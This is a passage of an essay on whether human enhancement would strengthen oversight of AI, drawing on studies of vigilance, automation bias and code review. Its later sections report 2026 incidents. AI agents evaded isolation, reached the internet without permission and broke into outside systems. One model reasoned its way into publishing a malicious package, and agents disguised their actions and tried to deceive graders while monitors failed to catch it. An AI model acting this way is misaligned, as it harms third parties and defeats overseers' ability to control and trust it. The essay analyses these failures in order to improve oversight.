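| 0.24 | 3.2% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% |
| 0.77 | 7.9% |

If two critics' errors correlate at 0.39, the average among the nine judges, the second critic catches just over half of what the first missed, compared with nine-tenths if their errors were independent. These correlations come from judging and forecasting tasks, so the figures for finding bugs could differ.

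Choosing different models helps because their errors are less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training. An AI reviewer is therefore a poor independent check on code written by the same model.

A panel's disagreements are also useful, but only to someone who can resolve them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so an overseer who could always recognise the right answer would have done much better than the vote or the best model.

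### Small steps

Developers could also use nested oversight and make each new system only slightly more capable than the last, so that people could still check most of its work with tools they already trust.

Small steps give people more chances to catch a mistake before it becomes dangerous. They avoid the circularity of using AI to check AI only if each step adds some evidence that doesn't come from the previous tool, such as an experiment, a formal proof or a sample that people check by hand. Otherwise, a fault that the first tool doesn't detect may go unnoticed at every later step. Independent evidence will probably become scarcer as AI systems surpass human ability by more.

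### Loss of skill

All these replies depend on people who can do some of the checking themselves, but relying on AI may weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas (growths that can become cancerous). AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk,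 who conducted the study and suggested over-reliance on AI as a partial cause.

The study wasn't randomised, so the patients or the season could explain some of the difference. It covered only 1,443 examinations, in one country and with one AI system.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using it. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

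Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much.

An overseer who used AI tools every day would be more like the Polish doctors. Judging research is very different from spotting a growth on a screen, so any loss of skill could be much larger or smaller. But even a temporary loss would be serious if it left her unable to notice that her tool had gone wrong. The Decoder reports that experts want doctors to practise regularly without AI. Overseers could do the same by reviewing a random sample of work unaided before they see the tool's comments. This would maintain their skills and help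 reveal what the tool misses.

### What enhancement would add

Enhancement would let a person check more without help and take less on trust. An enhanced reviewer might notice the "/safedir" fault herself and understand the unfamiliar software without an explanation. She could also plant subtler faults to test her tools, write better statements for them to prove, and recognise the right answer more often when models disagree.

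The chain of trust would therefore start higher, but enhanced overseers would still need it. Suppose an ordinary expert can check 40% of an AI system's work unaided, and that this share halves with each new generation of AI. After three generations, she can check only 5%. An enhanced expert who started at 80% would reach 5% after four. Doubling what an expert can check unaided would delay the same dependence on tools by only one generation.

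That extra generation could still be valuable, because it might let people find a flaw in a tool before they use it to approve its successors.

### Enhancement designed with AI help

People might also use AI to develop human enhancement, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest on If Anyone Builds It. Carlsmith supports this too, if people do it ethically and cautiously. But if an AI system helped to enhance its own overseers, their judgement might depend on the system they were supposed to judge.

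Using AI to enhance the people who oversee AI is only partly circular, because people can test an enhancement without trusting the AI that designed it. Doctors can monitor the health of enhanced people, and psychologists can measure their reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares' objection that nobody can check AI-written alignment proposals therefore applies less strongly to biological enhancements.

Changes in motives or trust would be much harder to detect. A deceptive system might propose an enhancement that raised intelligence but also made people slightly more willing to believe AI. Intelligence tests wouldn't reveal this, and the enhanced people might not notice it themselves. With embryos, the effect could take twenty years to appear.

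The risk also depends on the enhancement method. An AI system that ranked genetic variants already common in healthy people would have few ways to hide anything, and independent geneticists could repeat its analysis. If it designed new genes, geneticists would have less evidence to check its work against. A brain implant that ran AI software would be the riskiest, because an update could change its effects after testing.

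Developers could reduce the danger by using a narrow system trained only on biology, and by keeping the systems that the enhanced people will oversee out of the design work. Unenhanced people could check the new overseers without relying on the AI system's assessment, by testing the results and comparing the judgement of people enhanced in different ways. They might still miss a subtle change in people more intelligent than themselves.

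## Whether oversight fails from lack of intelligence or from attention and incentives

Enhancement and AI tools would both help an overseer understand an AI system's work. But an overseer who is capable of understanding a problem can still fail to stop it. Oversight has four common causes of failure, and enhancement would affect each differently:

| Cause | Example | What enhancement could change |
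| --- | --- | --- |
| She could not understand the problem | The flaw is in mathematics she has never learned | Possibly a lot |
| She did not look | She approves a long report without reading it | A little, if she reads faster or concentrates better |
| She had a reason not to object | Stopping the system would delay a launch | Probably nothing |
| She lacked the power to stop the system | Her manager overrules her | Nothing directly |

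The engineers who opposed launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 lacked the authority to stop it. They knew that cold could stiffen the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the night before the launch they recommended waiting. Managers at their company, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and seven astronauts died. More intelligent engineers might have argued more persuasively, but that authority would have helped more.

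Oversight works only if all four steps go right, so their chances multiply:

chance of success = looks × understands × objects × can stop it

Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer looks at half of all dangerous actions. She understands 80% of those she looks at and objects to 70% of those she understands, and 90% of her objections succeed in stopping the action. She would then stop about 25% of dangerous actions. Perfect understanding would raise this to about 32%, and looking at every action would raise it to about 50%.

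### Lapses and rare targets

In a 1948 study by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps, and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of these in the first half-hour and 26% in the second. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) found that during such declines people get worse at telling signals apart, become more reluctant to report them, and lapse completely more often. Peter Hancock (2013) argues that the decline comes largely from the dull tasks that experimenters and employers impose. If he is right, redesigning the job would help more than enhancing the person doing it.

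People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Expertise doesn't remove this effect. Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) found that radiologists missed 12% of breast cancers in a test set where half the cases had cancer. When the researchers mixed cases from that set into ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists missed 30%.

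Enhancement might reduce lapses of attention. Nash Unsworth and colleagues (2010) found that people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, had fewer very slow responses on a monotonous reaction-time test. But radiologists, who are already able and highly trained, still missed a larger share of cancers when cancer was rare. Airports use a cheaper remedy, inserting fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags so that screeners see targets more often.

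### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) tested it with students flying a simulated aircraft. Students with working instruments but no automated aid missed 3% of the events they had to respond to. Students who also had an aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to point out.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found the same bias in 27 radiologists who rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20% and 46%. Experience provided partial protection, so enhancement might too if it made people better at reaching their own verdict.

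Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because they create a false sense of security and let agencies adopt flawed algorithms while avoiding responsibility for the harm. He would require an agency to show evidence that people can oversee a particular algorithm before adopting it.

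Green was writing about tools such as those that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. An overseer of advanced AI might have better training and more time than a judge or caseworker. But Green's test would still be useful, because it would show whether an enhanced overseer caught more errors.

### More than anyone can read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

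If these averaged 100 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need:

70,000 × 100 ÷ 250 = 28,000 minutes ≈ 467 hours

An enhanced person who read twice as fast would still need 233 hours. The board was active for about five days, so keeping up with it would have taken 12 ordinary people reading eight hours a day, or six enhanced people. Enhancing six people would therefore have added as much reading capacity as hiring six more.

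The agents' full records were far longer. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If each were two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person would need about 130,000 hours to read them all, or 65 years of full-time work. Doubling that person's reading speed would reduce this to about 33 years.

METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph. The investigators saw no evidence that the agents had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. They couldn't check most of what the agents told them, even though AI assistance is supposed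 to solve the problem of having too much to read.

Even the messages people read were hard to interpret without a lot of context. An enhanced investigator might have understood them sooner and chosen better samples to check by hand. Enhancement would probably help more with interpretation and sampling than with reading speed.

### A hundred false alarms

Rare problems also make alarms less informative. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of an AI system's actions is harmful. A reviewer recognises 99% of the harmful actions, but also raises a false alarm over 1% of the harmless ones. If *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of those she recognises and *f* her false alarm rate, then:

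share of alarms that are real = *ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The answer is just under 1%. The table shows what would happen over a million actions, of which 100 are harmful:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | False alarms per real one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognises 99%, false alarms 1% | 99 | about 10,000 | 101 |
| Recognises 99.9%, false alarms 1% | about 100 | about 10,000 | 100 |
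| Recognises 99%, false alarms 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 10 |
| Two reviewers like the first, one after the other | 98 | about 100 | 1 |

Making the reviewer better at spotting harm hardly helps, because she already catches nearly all of it. Enhancement would help if it reduced her false alarms, but a second, unenhanced reviewer who checked every alarm could reduce them further if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent.

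Real reviewers would probably do worse than the table suggests. Someone who has investigated a hundred false alarms in a row may start dismissing alarms, and would then miss real problems.

### Code review under a target

AI-written software is a case where the amount of work to check grows faster than the number of people checking it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of code changes they completed.

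The company reached its target after ten months. By then the total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The way they reviewed also changed:

| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
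| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Nothing suggests that the reviewers had become less able. They had more to read, and the target rewarded completed changes. A reviewer twice as fast could have handled the extra changes, but the typical change had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer faced roughly 3.5 times as many lines.

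He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, however. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. Perhaps the automated reviews caught what people would have caught, or perhaps many of the earlier human reviews had added little. These measures would not detect undiscovered security holes or code that would be hard to maintain later.

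Other studies suggest that reviewers elsewhere face similar pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the volume of code led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The software company StrongDM no longer has people review code, and its instructions to its agents forbid it.

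### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion describes several points at which the company might have prevented it:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software, as a message board and a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.
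- On 5 July, after Artifactory had failed, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion only on 20 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The responders on 27 June had worked out what the agents were doing. Yet in early July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and its significance. A more intelligent responder might have foreseen where the agents' behaviour was heading, although it looks more obvious in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't explain why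 staff let the test continue, so it is unclear whether they misjudged the danger or were reluctant to interrupt the work.

OpenAI also wasn't looking in the right place. It already had AI systems monitoring what its models wrote as they reasoned, but mainly when employees used the models for coding, rather than in research tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

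Several of OpenAI's changes since then concern the authority to stop an activity. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, the company now expects them to pause the activity. It is also clarifying who may stop a test and building tools to halt tests across the company. An overseer might need to act quickly, since the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several of its systems.

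Anthropic's failures came more clearly from not looking. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Anthropic told its Claude models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, the models did have access, and they broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not begin checking its records until 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

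Only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved in the incidents, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer with a 1% false alarm rate would have flagged about 1,400 harmless runs along with those six. But the speed of the search suggests the records were understandable once somebody looked. U.S. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

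Lack of understanding played a larger part earlier in the process. Anthropic says in a later assessment that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that finding a model's most worrying behaviours in advance remains difficult. People had looked for such behaviour without finding it, and more intelligent researchers might have designed a better test. Anthropic has since added a test in which the model faces a misconfigured task with no legitimate solution.

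Correcting the internet settings would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't sort their failures by these four causes, and some of the failures have more than one. A reasonable classification would be:

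| Failure | Main cause | Would more intelligence have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June | Misjudged the danger, or had reasons not to stop | Perhaps |
| OpenAI didn't monitor reasoning in research tests | Did not look | A little |
| OpenAI hadn't settled who could stop a test | Unclear power | No |
| Anthropic missed its incidents for up to three months | Did not look | A little |
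| Anthropic's audits missed severe misalignment | Could not recognise it | Probably |

### Reasons not to object

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that changing incentives can greatly improve oversight without making the overseers more intelligent. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly chose some factories for a different system, in which the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

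Independent investigators of AI companies face a milder version of this conflict. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it depends on companies' permission to investigate them. It says in a footnote that it worried its investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its conclusions. An enhanced investigator would need the same permission, and might be better at anticipating what would annoy the companies.

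California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026). The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. If the court agrees, the remedy would be to change what the company gains or loses by taking such risks, which employing cleverer overseers would not do.

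### Whether intelligence protects against bias

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced people would notice when they were rationalising. If they are right, enhancement might also help with the third cause, because an overseer could recognise that she was approving a system only because it suited her.

Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues (2023) gave 331 people tests of intelligence and of rational thinking, such as using probabilities correctly. The correlation between the two was 0.54, which is strong for psychology but leaves much of the variation in rational thinking unexplained.

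Whether intelligence helps depends on the bias. Stanovich and West (2008) found that more able students were better at avoiding some errors, including belief bias. But they were just as likely as others to judge a decision by its outcome, or to continue with a bad plan because they had already invested in it. The last error would be particularly dangerous in someone overseeing an expensive AI system. The participants were all university students, whose range of ability is narrow, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit.

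People also tend to think they are less biased than others. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found that this blind spot was, if anything, slightly larger in people with higher cognitive ability.

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) showed about 1,100 Americans a table of made-up results on whether a gun ban reduced crime. People who were better with numbers were more likely to interpret the table correctly, but mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. The earlier claim that ability makes such bias worse may therefore be wrong, but neither study found that ability reduces it.

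One of Anthropic's incidents shows how a capable reasoner can reason its way out of a correct conclusion. Claude Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet. It then found reasons to believe it was in a simulation, and published the package. A newer Anthropic model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, so greater capability may help. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents, and evidence from AI models may not apply to human reasoning.

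Someone seven standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, far beyond anyone in these studies, might notice her own rationalising much more often than anyone does now, or might only rationalise more convincingly. Enhancement programmes would need to test for this directly, because an intelligence test wouldn't show which had happened.

### Failures that only a better mind would see

Today's AI systems often make their misbehaviour easy to recognise. OpenAI found that its models wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive automated graders. According to METR, agents disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts, but the experiments were small and the disguises were easy to spot.

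A more capable system might leave fewer clues. METR acknowledges that sufficiently successful tampering might not be detectable from a transcript. A harmful plan could also consist of steps that each look reasonable to anyone who doesn't understand the whole. Staff who read every word would then approve it in good faith.

The balance between the four causes would then be very different. If the overseer in the first example understood only 10% of the dangerous actions she looked at, instead of 80%, she would stop about 3% of all dangerous actions. Looking at every action would raise this only to 6%, while perfect understanding would raise it to 32%. Enhancement could therefore be valuable if it substantially raised her understanding.

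The incidents of 2026 can't show how close that situation is. Companies report an incident only after somebody has recognised it and worked out what happened. Failures that nobody understands go unreported, so closer attention would probably have prevented a smaller share of all failures than of the known incidents.
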